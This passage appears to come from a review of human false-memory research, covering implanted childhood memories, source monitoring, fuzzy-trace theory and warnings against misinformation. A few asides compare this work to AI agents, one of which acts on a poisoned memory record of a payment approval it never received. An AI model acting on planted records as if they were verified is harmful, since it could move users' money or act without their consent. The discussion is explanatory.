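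Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the average across these studies cannot be an upper limit, because it includes conditions designed to produce few false memories. They also argued that a graduate student who meets a volunteer a few times applies much less pressure than a therapist who sees a vulnerable client for months. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it, and a therapist would rarely have a parent's testimony to offer. Scoboria and Mazzoni (2017), in *Invited commentary on Brewin and Andrews (2016)*, objected that the focus on full memories neglects belief, which can change behaviour without any recollection.

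The proportion of people found to have false memories depends heavily on the criteria used to identify them. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of students given the suggestion that they had committed a crime as teenagers developed rich false memories of it. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reports that a later team applied two established coding schemes to the same data and got 26% and 30%.

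The argument resumed when the critics obtained Murphy's transcripts. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin checked the reports that Murphy's coders had classed as false memories for six suggested details, such as crying and the elderly woman. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Being lost was not recalled by 20% of those with full memories and 58% of those with partial ones. About half described other experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate might be as low as 4%.

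Drouin and colleagues summarize two replies. *Still Lost in the Mall* argues that fragments of real experience don't make a memory true, since people build all memories partly from such fragments. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to giving all six details equal weight. One of the six was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned.

The 35% figure looks too high as a rate of memories for the whole event, because it includes people who don't recall being lost. But 4% looks too low, because a person who moves a real fright on a beach to a shopping centre, and adds an elderly rescuer, does have a false memory of the shopping centre. The most useful single figure for this event and this amount of pressure may be the 14% who said they remembered getting lost.

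### Imagination inflation

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely to have happened, an effect called imagination inflation. In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Loftus and two co-workers had 38 students rate how likely it was that certain events, such as breaking a window with a hand, had happened to them as children. The students then imagined some of the events and rated all of them again. Among events they had first thought unlikely, ratings rose for 34% of those they imagined and 25% of those they did not.

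The second figure shows why a comparison is necessary. Very low ratings tend to rise when people repeat a questionnaire, and thinking about childhood may remind them of real events. Brewin and Andrews found a significant effect of imagination in 11 of 17 tests. The effect was usually a point or less on an eight-point scale, and the average rating stayed in the half of the scale nearer to "did not happen". Only a minority of people changed their ratings, and a small rise at that end of the scale means they were less sure that the event did not happen, not that they remembered it. Nash and colleagues reply that such studies usually aim to find out how imagining an event affects people's confidence that it was real, rather than to create false memories.

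People can mistake an imagined event for a real one because imagining it produces a detailed picture. In source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from, people tend to treat such detail as a sign that the event really happened. The effort of constructing the scene is a clue that it was invented, but a person may later recall the picture without the effort. Scoboria and colleagues add that people may accept weaker evidence when they think a relative has vouched for the event. Much of the picture can also be accurate, because a person asked to imagine getting lost in a shop will probably picture one they know.

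### Edited photographs

People seem to find a photograph more convincing than a relative's word. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and co-workers edited childhood photographs of 20 students to show them on a hot-air balloon ride that none of them had taken. Seven students reported at least a partial memory of the ride at the first interview and ten at the third, though only four of those ten memories were clear. Drouin and colleagues describe a Norwegian version in which eight of 20 students came to remember a ride on a Viking ship, six of them clearly.

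But when Garry and Wade compared the two methods directly in 2005, a written description of the balloon ride worked better than the edited photograph. The description led 82% of people to report some image or memory of the ride, compared with 50% for the photograph. They argue that a picture fixes how the scene looked, whereas a text leaves people to fill in the details from their own lives.

A genuine photograph can make a false story more likely to produce a false memory. Stephen Lindsay and colleagues falsely told students that they had once put Slime, a toy, in a teacher's desk. Of those who also saw their real class photograph from that time, 65% seemed to believe that they were remembering the prank, compared with 23% of those who did not see one. These percentages do not include students who described images of the prank but did not experience them as memories. The photograph did not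 show the prank, but it gave students faces to include when they imagined it.

Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe a study of AI-edited photographs. It did not test memories of whole events, because participants had already seen the original pictures.

### Which ingredients matter

An implantation study usually combines a trusted source, a plausible story, encouragement to elaborate and repeated attempts to recall. Because these are used together, a high rate of false memories does not show which of them caused it.

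Elaboration has the best direct evidence. In 1996 Hyman and Joel Pentland guided some students through imagining the punch-bowl accident and asked others only to think about it. Clear false memories formed in 25% of the first group and 9% of the second, although the students who imagined the accident were no more confident in what they recalled. In another experiment, adding personal details to the Slime story raised the share of people with any recollection from 36% to 68%.

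The evidence on **plausibility** is thinner. In 1997, Kathy Pezdek and co-workers suggested two events to 20 people. Three accepted the story about the mall, and none accepted one about receiving an enema. The group was small, and the events differ in more than plausibility. Other researchers told people that enemas had been common when they were children, which increased their belief that they might have had one but produced no memories of it. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) reports a recent experiment in which plausible events produced more false beliefs only when people thought the event had happened just once.

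Neither the original mall study nor its replication isolates the effect of a trusted source, because every participant thought a relative had supplied the story. In a related method, false feedback, a computer program or a therapist tells people that an event probably happened to them. Belief rises more in these studies than in those that use imagination alone, which is consistent with credibility having an effect. But most of the studies with large increases also told people to imagine the event.

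The effect of **repetition** is the hardest to judge. False memories became more common with each interview in Murphy's study, but not in Loftus and Pickrell's. Neither study had a group that waited as long without interviews, so time and more private thought could also explain the increase in Murphy's study. Three imagination experiments varied how many times people imagined an event, up to five, and found no significant inflation at all.

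### Believing, remembering and acting

False belief is more common than false memory and can occur without it. In two of the studies that Scoboria and colleagues pooled, participants rated how strongly they believed that the suggested event had happened. On average, those who showed no sign of remembering the event believed in it about as strongly as those with rich false memories. Overall, 28% of participants gave the highest possible rating.

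Belief also seems to matter more than memory for what people do. Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015) combined eight experiments, with 1,369 participants in total, in which researchers suggested false childhood experiences with food, such as getting sick after eating something. According to Scoboria and colleagues, the results indicate that once people believed such a story strongly enough, remembering it as well had no further effect on their behaviour. Much of this evidence concerns what people say they intend to eat, though a few studies have found small changes in what they ate in the laboratory.

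People may want better evidence when more is at stake. Murphy and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened. Even those who said they remembered getting lost rated their willingness at 5.3 out of 10 on average for that event, compared with 7.2 for the true events.

If an agent's memory store contains a false record that its user approved a payment last month, the agent can make the payment without anything like a recollection of the approval. The closest human result is a false belief that someone acts on, so the rate at which agents act on false records should not be compared with the 14% or 35% of people who remember a false event.

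## How people judge where a memory came from

After three interviews about a spilled punch bowl, a student who can picture an outdoor wedding has to decide whether the picture is a memory or came from the interviews. *Source Monitoring*, a 1993 paper by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, gives the most influential account of how people make such decisions. Johnson and Karen Mitchell later summarised it in an encyclopedia article of the same name.

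According to the source monitoring framework, people judge where a memory came from by comparing its features with what they expect of memories from various sources, and this process produces both accurate and mistaken judgements. Brain imaging gives this some support. In an experiment described in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017), people who named the wrong source showed brain activity typical of the source they named, much as people who were right did.

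### The cues people use

People judge where a memory came from by how much they can see or hear in it, where and when the event seems to have happened, how it felt, and what they were thinking at the time. If Anna's memory of the van includes the glare on its windscreen, she will probably conclude that she saw the van. These cues are fallible because different sources can produce memories with similar qualities. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. People who are distracted during an event, or absorbed in their own feelings about it, may also remember what happened without the details that would identify the source.

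Johnson and Carol Raye developed part of this theory in 1981 to explain reality monitoring, which is how people tell memories of outside events from memories of what they only thought or imagined. Memories of real events usually have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while those of imagined events usually have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Researchers have since tested language models for a similar ability.

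If people rely on sensory detail, imagining something in more detail should cause more mistakes. *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences* tested this prediction. Blindfolded people tasted four common fruits and imagined tasting four others, concentrating on either a few of each fruit's sensory qualities or many. A week later, they went through 12 fruit names and said whether they had tasted each fruit, imagined it or neither. They judged accurately when they had imagined only a few qualities, but tended to think they had really tasted the fruit when they had imagined many.

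The memory of an imagined event can also include details from a real one. Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found that people were most likely to wrongly claim they had seen something when they had both heard it and pictured it. They made fewer errors when they had only heard it, only pictured it, or imagined both the sight and the sound. Something similar may have happened when a real class photograph made the Slime story more convincing.

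People sometimes describe real and suggested memories differently. *Qualities of the unreal* (1986) compared people who had seen a yield sign in a series of slides with people to whom it had only been suggested. The second group described the sign at greater length, hedged more, and said more about their own reasoning but less about how the sign looked. However, people who read the descriptions could tell the two kinds apart only modestly better than chance.

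### Quick and careful judgements

Most source judgements are quick. A memory seems vivid, so the person takes it to be real. Sometimes people reason more slowly, as in Johnson and Mitchell's example of someone who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that weekend.

People also need less information to recognise something than to work out its source (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024, *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*). When experimenters make people answer at once, people can recognise an item sooner than they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it. If the investigator hurries Anna, she may know only that "grey" has something to do with the van.

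How much evidence people require depends on the task. Someone telling a story at dinner may accept a vague impression that they would question in court. People make more errors when they set a low standard, have little time or are distracted. Making people consider the source of a memory should therefore reduce the misinformation effect, even if their memories don't change.

Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989. They showed people a picture, then had them read either an accurate description of it or one that mentioned objects it did not contain. In a surprise test, half the people answered yes or no when asked if each object had been in the picture. The other half said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. On the yes/no test, misled people claimed to have seen more of the suggested objects than people who had read the accurate text. This misinformation effect disappeared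 when people were asked for the source.

Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, describes how Lindsay and Johnson then dealt with two weaknesses. People taking the yes/no test might have said yes to objects they knew only from the text, so Lindsay and Johnson now asked them whether they remembered seeing each object. The instructions for the source test had also revealed that some objects appeared only in the text, so Lindsay and Johnson removed that hint. The results were the same.

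Both experiments tested people right after they read the text, when they presumably still remembered a lot about the source. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a week's delay, and the source test still prevented the effect. The test also worked in *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, an experiment with 128 older adults, who usually have more trouble remembering sources. Nuest found that people with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were also easier to mislead, which would make sense if they pictured what the text described and then relied on visual detail to judge what they had seen.

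In Meade and Roediger's experiments, however, a source test failed to protect many participants from the actor's false recollections. Asking about the source can help only if the person has information about it that they would otherwise have ignored. Lindsay and Johnson's misleading text also added objects to the picture without contradicting anything in it, so their result does not show how reading about a yield sign affects the memory of a stop sign.

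In another experiment from 1989, Lindsay and Johnson had people read the misleading text before they saw the picture, and still found a misinformation effect. This is hard to explain by overwriting, because people had no memory of the picture when they read the text, but it fits source confusion, which can happen in either order. However, Wiechert and colleagues found no effect when they presented the misinformation before their video-game accident, so the evidence conflicts.

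### When people know that the account was wrong

People may also report a suggested detail because they defer to the account. An experiment by Lindsay in 1990 removed that reason. People saw slides of a theft in an office and then received a misleading account of it. Before the test, Lindsay told them, truthfully, that the account did not contain the right answer to any question. Anyone who remembered that a detail came from the account therefore had good reason to leave it out.

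Lindsay made the slides and the account easy to confuse for some people. They received the account soon after the slides, in similar circumstances, and took the test two days later. They still reported suggested details as things they had seen. Others received the account two days after the slides, in different circumstances and shortly before the test. They mostly avoided reporting the suggested details, but the misleading information still made them worse at recalling the true ones, even though they knew where the false details came from.

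*Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994) examined that second kind of harm. In the first experiment, 72 students watched slides that included a coffee jar, a magazine, a soft drink can and a tool, then read an account that gave the wrong brand or type for two of the four. They took a memory test 12 minutes after the slides. The researchers told them that the account contained errors and asked them to write down both versions of a detail if they remembered two. The students recalled 36.8% of the details the account had contradicted and 47.2% of those it had described neutrally.

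Guessing could account for about half of that gap. Belli and colleagues put 36 other students through the same procedure without showing them the details. These students' guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time for neutral details and 2.8% for contradicted ones. A gap of about 12 points remained among eight details where guessing did not produce this difference, although the researchers chose those eight after seeing the guesses. After three more experiments, they concluded from all four that guessing did not explain the impaired recall.

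Source confusion was less common in the first experiment. The students gave a suggested detail 117 times, and in 11 of those cases they wrote it twice, which meant they believed they had both seen it and read about it.

### Separating a lost source from a biased guess

Even on a source test, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, developed models that estimate memory and guessing separately. Suppose a test mixes items that people saw (source A), items that they read about (source B) and new items, and people answer "seen", "read" or "new" to each. The model uses five probabilities:

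- *D* is the probability that a person recognises an old item as old.
- *d* is the probability that someone who recognises an item also remembers its source.
- *a* is the probability of guessing "seen" for an item that the person recognises but whose source they don't remember.
- *b* is the probability of guessing that an item is old without recognising it.
- *g* is the probability of then guessing "seen".

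A person can correctly answer "seen" for an item from source A in three ways, so the total probability is

P = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

If *D* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, a person who saw an item recognises it and remembers its source with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. They recognise it but only guess its source correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. They fail to recognise it but correctly guess both that it appeared before and that they saw it with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. The total probability of answering "seen" is 0.63, of which only 0.40 comes from remembering the source. For an item that the person only read about, the answer "seen" can come only from the two kinds of guess, so its probability is 0.23.

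If this error rises from 23% to 35%, people may remember sources less well, or they may be more inclined to guess "seen". The table shows one example of each, with *D*, *b* and *g* unchanged.

| | *d* | *a* | Seen items called "seen" | Read items called "seen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% | 23% |
| Lost source | 0.2 | 0.5 | 51% | 35% |
| Biased guessing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 75% | 35% |

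The error rate is the same in the last two rows, but the answers for seen items differ. Subtracting the last column from the one before it removes the guesses and leaves *D* × *d*. This difference is 40 points at the start, 16 when people have lost the source, and still 40 when only their guessing has changed.

To find *d*, researchers also need *D*, which they can work out from the new items. In this example, people call 86% of old items old and 30% of new items old, and the calls on new items are all guesses. That gives *D* = (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.8, and dividing 0.40 by 0.8 gives *d* = 0.5.

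This version assumes that people remember both sources equally well, which is often untrue. For example, people tend to remember pictures better than words, and things they thought of themselves better than things they read. In *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*, Riefer, Hu and Batchelder showed that biased answers had made source tests hard to interpret in research on both effects, and offered a model that separates bias from memory in these cases too.

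Critics have also questioned the model's assumption that memory for a source is all or nothing. In signal-detection theory, evidence comes in degrees and people decide how much is enough, which seems closer to Johnson's description of source monitoring. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) defended their model as a good approximation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* reports fits of a later version of it and a signal-detection model to data from five experiments, and concludes that they are at least equally valid for measuring bias. The choice between them therefore matters more for explaining how memory works than for measuring bias.

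When people don't remember a source, they may pick whichever one has supplied more of that kind of item, or whichever seems most plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it agrees with the paper's politics. Research reviewed in *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* suggests that such expectations affect the guess but not the memory of the source. These guesses are often right, because what a source publishes usually resembles what it has published before, but they fail when someone imitates a trustworthy source.

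If neither an AI agent's note nor anything else in the store records where the note came from, then *d* is zero for that note. The reader can judge its origin only by its content and wording, and Ben's false support number could easily look like something from the printer manual.

A person may have a low *d* because they never stored the source, have lost it, or cannot retrieve it without help. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, designed a test that makes stored information about sources easier to retrieve, so that researchers can begin to distinguish these cases.

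### The sleeper effect

Forgetting a source is most harmful when the source was the main reason to doubt the claim. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as nuclear-powered submarines, and attributed each one to an author the students either trusted or did not trust. At first, the articles with trusted authors changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because those articles had lost some of their influence and the others had gained some. Psychologists call this delayed gain the **sleeper effect**.

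A later experiment suggests that the students could still remember who wrote the articles, but that the writers no longer came to mind when they thought about the topic. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants who had given the talk they heard three weeks earlier, and the speaker's credibility again affected how far they agreed with it.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and by the 1970s some doubted that it existed. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and co-workers found that it appeared reliably if people learned that the source was untrustworthy only after reading the message. They argued that the message and the warning both lose influence over time, but the warning loses it faster. If the warning comes first, people can discount the message as they read it, so it has less influence to regain later.

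These experiments show that someone can reject a claim because of its source and later be influenced by it without any new evidence. They measured opinions, not memories of an event, so they do not show that a sleeper effect would make Anna remember a grey van.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed **fuzzy-trace theory**, the main rival to the source monitoring framework. In this theory, people store two traces of an experience at the same time. The verbatim trace holds the exact details, including the source, and the gist trace holds the meaning. Verbatim traces fade faster. A false memory arises when something fits the gist and the person cannot retrieve a verbatim trace that would rule it out.

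The source monitoring account and fuzzy-trace theory explain one well-known memory error differently. People who hear a list of words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", which was not on it. In the source monitoring account, they thought of "needle" while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. In fuzzy-trace theory, they can make this error without having thought of "needle" while listening, because the word fits the meaning of the list.

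The two theories can explain many of the same results. Lindsay and Johnson asked people to name the source of each object, which may have led people to apply a stricter standard or prompted them to retrieve verbatim traces. Both theories also predict that people become easier to mislead as the details of an event fade.

The source monitoring account and fuzzy-trace theory differ more clearly in their predictions about children. Young children are worse than adults at telling sources apart, so if false memories came only from poor source judgements, young children should always have more of them. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts the opposite for word lists, because young children are worse at noticing the meaning that the words share. Brainerd, Reyna and co-workers found that false memories of words like "needle" increase between early childhood and adulthood. This is good evidence that gist matters,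 but it doesn't refute the source monitoring account, because adults may also think of "needle" more often as they listen and so have more thoughts to mistake for words they heard.

A better test would vary meaning and source independently. Researchers could present the same false details in a voice and setting that either resembled the original event or did not. The source monitoring framework predicts more errors when the presentation resembles the event. Lindsay's 1990 experiment found this pattern, but its two groups also received the account at different times. Researchers could then keep the presentation the same and compare false details that fit the gist of the event with ones that don't. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts a large difference, although the source monitoring framework allows for some difference because people also use plausibility as a cue.

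False memories with specific sensory details are harder for fuzzy-trace theory to explain. If someone remembers "needle" in a particular speaker's voice, the voice cannot have come from the meaning of the list. Brainerd and Reyna answer that a strong gist can produce a vivid illusion of remembering, which they call phantom recollection. In the source monitoring account, the person has taken the voice they heard say the real words and attached it to a word they only thought of. Henkel and colleagues' finding about sights and sounds makes this explanation plausible.

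An agent that extracts facts from a conversation and discards the log keeps something like a gist without a verbatim trace, although it loses the exact words at once, while people lose them gradually. In Anna's case, the gist of a van hitting a parked car fits a white van and a grey one equally well. That may explain why she didn't notice the neighbour's mistake, but not why she later says grey rather than another wrong colour, such as blue. To say grey, she must have remembered the colour from the neighbour's remark and lost track of where she heard it.

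## Trials of ways to protect and correct human memory

Anna may still remember a white van, even though the neighbour's "grey" comes to mind first. If so, an investigator could help by telling her that the neighbour arrived late. But the neighbour may also have correctly mentioned a ladder on the van's roof. Anna will reject the grey paint and keep the ladder if the warning improves her **discrimination**, but she will doubt both if it only makes her more **cautious**.

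Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by testing true details from the suspect account as well as false ones. They can also look at what people say instead of the false detail, because rejecting "grey" doesn't help the investigator much if Anna then says "blue".

### Warnings before the misinformation

In 1982 Edith Greene, Loftus and a co-worker showed people pictures of a burglary and then a misleading report, supposedly by a police cadet. They told some people that the cadet was inexperienced. According to Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014), this warning reduced the misinformation effect if it came before the report but not after. People warned beforehand also spent longer reading the report, perhaps because they were checking it against their memory.

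Karanian and colleagues examined how such a pre-warning affects the brain. Their 43 participants watched the film about the jewellery robbery, took a first memory test and then listened to the recorded summary in a scanner. Before playing the summary, the researchers told 21 participants that the team could not verify it and that they should answer only from the film. The other 22 received no warning. The table shows how often each group chose the right answer on the final test.

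| What the summary said | No warning | Pre-warning |
|---|---|---|
| The true detail | 82% | 78% |
| Only a general description | 63% | 64% |
| A false detail | 37% | 59% |

The warned group still did much better on details that the summary had repeated correctly. If these people had simply ignored the summary, their scores in the three rows would have been about the same. Their four-point loss on the correctly repeated details was not statistically significant, but a study this small could fail to detect a modest loss.

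The wrong answers also suggest that the warning helped people distinguish the false detail from what they had seen. The warned group chose the false detail 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group. If the warning had only led people to avoid that answer and guess among the other three, their accuracy would have risen by about 8 points. It rose by 22, so most of the people who avoided the false detail because of the warning probably remembered what they had seen.

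The scans showed that warned people had more activity in a right frontal region when they heard a false detail in the summary. Other studies have linked this region to storing the source of information. Warned people also had less activity in a left frontal region throughout the summary, which may mean that they paid less attention overall. Karanian and colleagues suggest that people process a doubtful account less thoroughly, but also notice where it conflicts with their memory and store the false detail along with its source.

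This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because each of these regions has many functions. The researchers also expected a difference in the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, but did not find one. People with more activity in the right frontal region did better on the false details, but this link was calculated across both groups together, so it may partly reflect the warning's separate effects on brain activity and performance.

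Karanian has proposed that police warn witnesses about possible misinformation, according to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020). Blank and Launay are doubtful about warnings given before exposure, because investigators rarely know in advance what misinformation a witness will encounter, or from whom.

### Recording an early account

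An investigator who cannot predict the misinformation can still have Anna write down her account before she talks to anyone. Psychologists have developed a tool for this called the Self-Administered Interview, a set of instructions and questions that witnesses work through on their own. In studies cited by Brackmann (2016), people who completed it right after an event gave more correct information a week later than people who had recalled the event without the interview's structure or had not recalled it at all.

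Its value against misinformation is less certain. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2021), in *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation*, cite one study in which it seemed to reduce the misinformation effect and another in which it did not.

Early recall can also backfire, as it did in some of Jason Chan's experiments. In *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025) showed people the same robbery film. A day later, some people typed answers to 24 questions about it while others played a computer game. Everyone then listened to the summary and took a final test, whose questions the first group had already answered. The analysis covered 122 people.

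People who were tested on an event before receiving a later account of it correctly remembered 30% of the details that the account contradicted, compared with 40% for people who had not been tested early. But they also remembered 73% of the details that the account repeated correctly, compared with 53%. This fits the explanation that early questions make people learn more from a later account, whether it is true or false. The early test did not make people more cautious or better at telling true details from false ones. Asking people to describe the event freely may be safer than asking them specific questions.

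Wulff and colleagues also tested whether a warning could undo the harm. Among people who had taken the early test, a warning straight after the summary raised accuracy on contradicted details from 23% to 36%. In a second experiment, the warning and the final test came a day after the summary, and the warning no longer helped. But Chan and co-workers had found that a warning given promptly still worked when the final test came 48 hours later. These results suggest that a warning needs to come soon after the misinformation, but can still help if the final test is delayed. The comparison is imperfect, because Chan's participants took their first test straight after the event rather than a day later.

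An early written account lets the investigator compare the two versions if Anna later changes her story, an advantage that doesn't depend on her memory.

### Warnings after the misinformation

Investigators usually find out about misinformation after the witness has heard it. Blank and Launay combined 25 studies of post-warnings, all given immediately before the memory test. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size. Accuracy improved on the details about which people had been misled, with almost no loss of accuracy on control details.

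A warning given at that point can't change how people stored the event or the misleading account, only what they retrieve and decide to report. Much of the usual misinformation effect must therefore arise during retrieval and reporting, which is evidence against the idea that misinformation generally overwrites the original memory.

However, some of the people who improved may not have recovered the original memory. On a test with two options, a person who realises that the yield sign came from the questionnaire can choose the stop sign by elimination. The improvement in Wulff and colleagues' study is better evidence of recovery, because their participants typed their answers and had no options to eliminate.

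The warnings in these studies ranged from vague to very specific:

- **Possible errors:** the account may contain mistakes, as in the warning about the inexperienced cadet.
- **Definite errors:** some of the things mentioned in the account were not in the slides.
- **No correct answers:** the account does not contain the right answer to any question on the test, as Lindsay told people in 1990.
- **Identified errors:** a particular detail is false. In a 1993 study, Daniel Wright told people that the woman in the slides did not have cereal with her breakfast. This almost eliminated the misinformation effect for that detail.

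The most specific warning requires the least from the witness, because the researcher has already worked out which details are true and which are false. An investigator who could do that would need the witness less.

Other warnings discredit the source. In a 2005 study by Gerald Echterhoff and co-workers, people read an account of a car accident and then learned that it came from the driver's own testimony in court. This also reduced the misinformation effect substantially. The warned participants took longer to answer questions about things the account had mentioned, and rated their memories of things they had really seen as more vivid. These results suggest that they paid closer attention to the source of each memory rather than rejecting everything in the account.

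Blank and Launay found that warnings seemed to work particularly well when they explained the purpose of the study. In these **enlightenment** procedures, researchers tell people before the memory test why they planted false information. People then know that they may have two conflicting versions in memory and should look for both. The explanation may also make them more willing to cooperate, whereas an unexplained warning could make them suspicious of the researchers. Only three of the 25 studies used this method, and it works only for someone who knows that misinformation was planted.

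Results varied widely between studies. Higham (2017) lists six studies in which post-warnings removed the misinformation effect completely and about as many in which a robust effect remained. The second group includes Lindsay's experiment, where the effect remained for people who had received the misleading account in circumstances similar to the original event.

Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, tested a warning in a setting where the sources are even harder to tell apart. Participants watched videos of four similar surveillance missions, then heard another agent describe the first one. Some of the false details were new, and others came from the other three missions. Half the participants then read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes and an instruction to rely on their own memory. The analysis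 covered 298 people.

The warning had no significant effect when people described the mission freely or answered open questions. On a multiple-choice test, it reduced how often people chose entirely new false details from about 25% to 16%. It did not help with details from the other missions, which people had seen on a different occasion. It also did not significantly increase the number of correct answers on any test. The warning seems to have made people more cautious rather than better at telling true details from false ones.

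Smołka and Rubínová suggest that repeated events may be too hard to tell apart for a warning to help. But they also used the vaguest type of warning, and no participants saw only one mission for comparison. The result could therefore be due to the vague warning, the repeated events or both.

Warnings lower people's trust in the account. Szpitalak and Polczyk tried instead to raise people's trust in their own memory. Participants wrote about their greatest achievements and received positive feedback on their memory. In three experiments, this led them to give fewer answers that matched the misinformation. The benefit came through greater confidence in memory rather than general self-confidence.

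This result supports the view that some misled people remember the truth but defer to the account. For them, more confidence leads to better answers. But confidence does not make anyone better at telling true memories from false ones, and it could lead a person with a false memory to reject an accurate correction.

### Reversing memories of whole events

When a whole childhood event is invented, a warning has to change how people judge the false memory, because they have no original memory to go back to.

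Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tried to reverse false memories without telling people which events were false. According to the news site Inverse, they studied 52 people with a median age of 23. Parents helped to choose plausible events that had not happened, such as getting lost or having an accident. Each person then had three interviews about a mixture of true and false events. With some people, the interviewer only built rapport and said that their parents had supplied the events. With others, the interviewer also used guided imagery, praised any details they produced and urged them to try harder.

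By the third interview, false memories had formed in 27% of cases under mild suggestion and 56% under strong suggestion. The researchers then took two steps, questioning people about the events again after each:

1. In **source sensitisation**, they reminded people that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story instead of from the event.
2. In **false memory sensitisation**, they explained that people reconstruct memories and that repeated attempts to remember can produce false ones.

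After both steps, the rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly where they had been at the first interview. People endorsed true events more often than false ones throughout. The repeated interviews and the sensitisation both affected true memories less than false ones, which is evidence that people became better at telling the two apart. The University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers works, described the study as the first to correct such memories without damaging true ones.

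Both groups went through the sensitisation, so the experiment cannot show what further neutral interviews alone would have done. Many people also stopped remembering the false event but still believed it had happened. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report in *Unringing the bell* that about 60% of the strong-suggestion group still accepted the event after the two steps. A year later, only 5% had a false memory, though about a quarter still either remembered the event or accepted that it had happened. The researchers had told everyone the truth by then, so the later improvement cannot be credited to sensitisation alone.

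Greene and colleagues measured the effect of simply telling the truth to the 123 people from the Irish replication of the mall study. At the end of the second interview, the interviewer revealed that the researchers had invented the mall story and explained why. Just before this, 17 people had reported a memory of the event, and another 64 had believed it had happened without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, 13 people still reported a memory, but only eight believed that the event had happened. Three days later, six of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey reported a memory and eight reported a belief.

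Belief in the event therefore fell sharply straight after the debriefing, while memories took longer to fade. Nine of the 13 people who still remembered the event at that point no longer believed it had happened. Clearer memories were more likely to persist. Only two people both remembered the event and believed in it three days later, and they seemed to be thinking of other occasions when they may really have got lost.

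Losing belief in a memory probably removes most of the risk, since belief appears to affect behaviour more than memory does. But some risk may remain. Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022), in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, argue that such memories can still have both helpful and harmful effects.

A debriefing tells people which event was false, so it doesn't train them to tell true memories from false ones. After the debriefing, Greene and colleagues asked about belief and memory only for the false event, so their results don't show whether people also began to doubt the true ones. Police also can't use this method when they don't know what happened, which is why sensitisation would be very valuable if it worked reliably.

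The evidence for sensitisation is mixed so far. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024), Spearing and colleagues showed misled witnesses of a mock crime a video about memory errors, which slightly improved their ability to tell accurate memories from inaccurate ones. In one experiment, accuracy on the misled details was about 64% for people who saw the video and 59% for those who watched an unrelated one. In another, the figures were 62% and 56%. The sensitised people's confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right, and they were less overconfident when they felt most certain.

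Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, found no benefit from training for memories of whole events. Students marked which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers told each student that they had marked five of these events as having happened, but the student had actually denied one of the five, such as losing their swimming trunks in a pool. After an imagination exercise, 18.4% said they remembered the denied event or believed it had happened. The next day, half the students learned about false memories and practised identifying the sources of details in short videos. The other half learned about music and played Tetris.

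The training did not reduce false reports, which came from 25.5% of the trained students and 25.2% of the others. Most of these reports were beliefs rather than memories. Reports of true events did not fall either, so the training made students neither better at telling true events from false ones nor more cautious overall. Bücken and colleagues suggest that the exercises may have been too easy, or too numerous to apply. They also point out that the false information seemed to come from the students' own earlier answers. People taught that relatives and interviewers can mislead them may not think to question what looks like their own record.

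### Retractions and replacement explanations

People can also keep using a claim they know has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the **continued influence effect**. Unlike the misinformation effect, it can occur even when people remember where the claim came from and that it was corrected.

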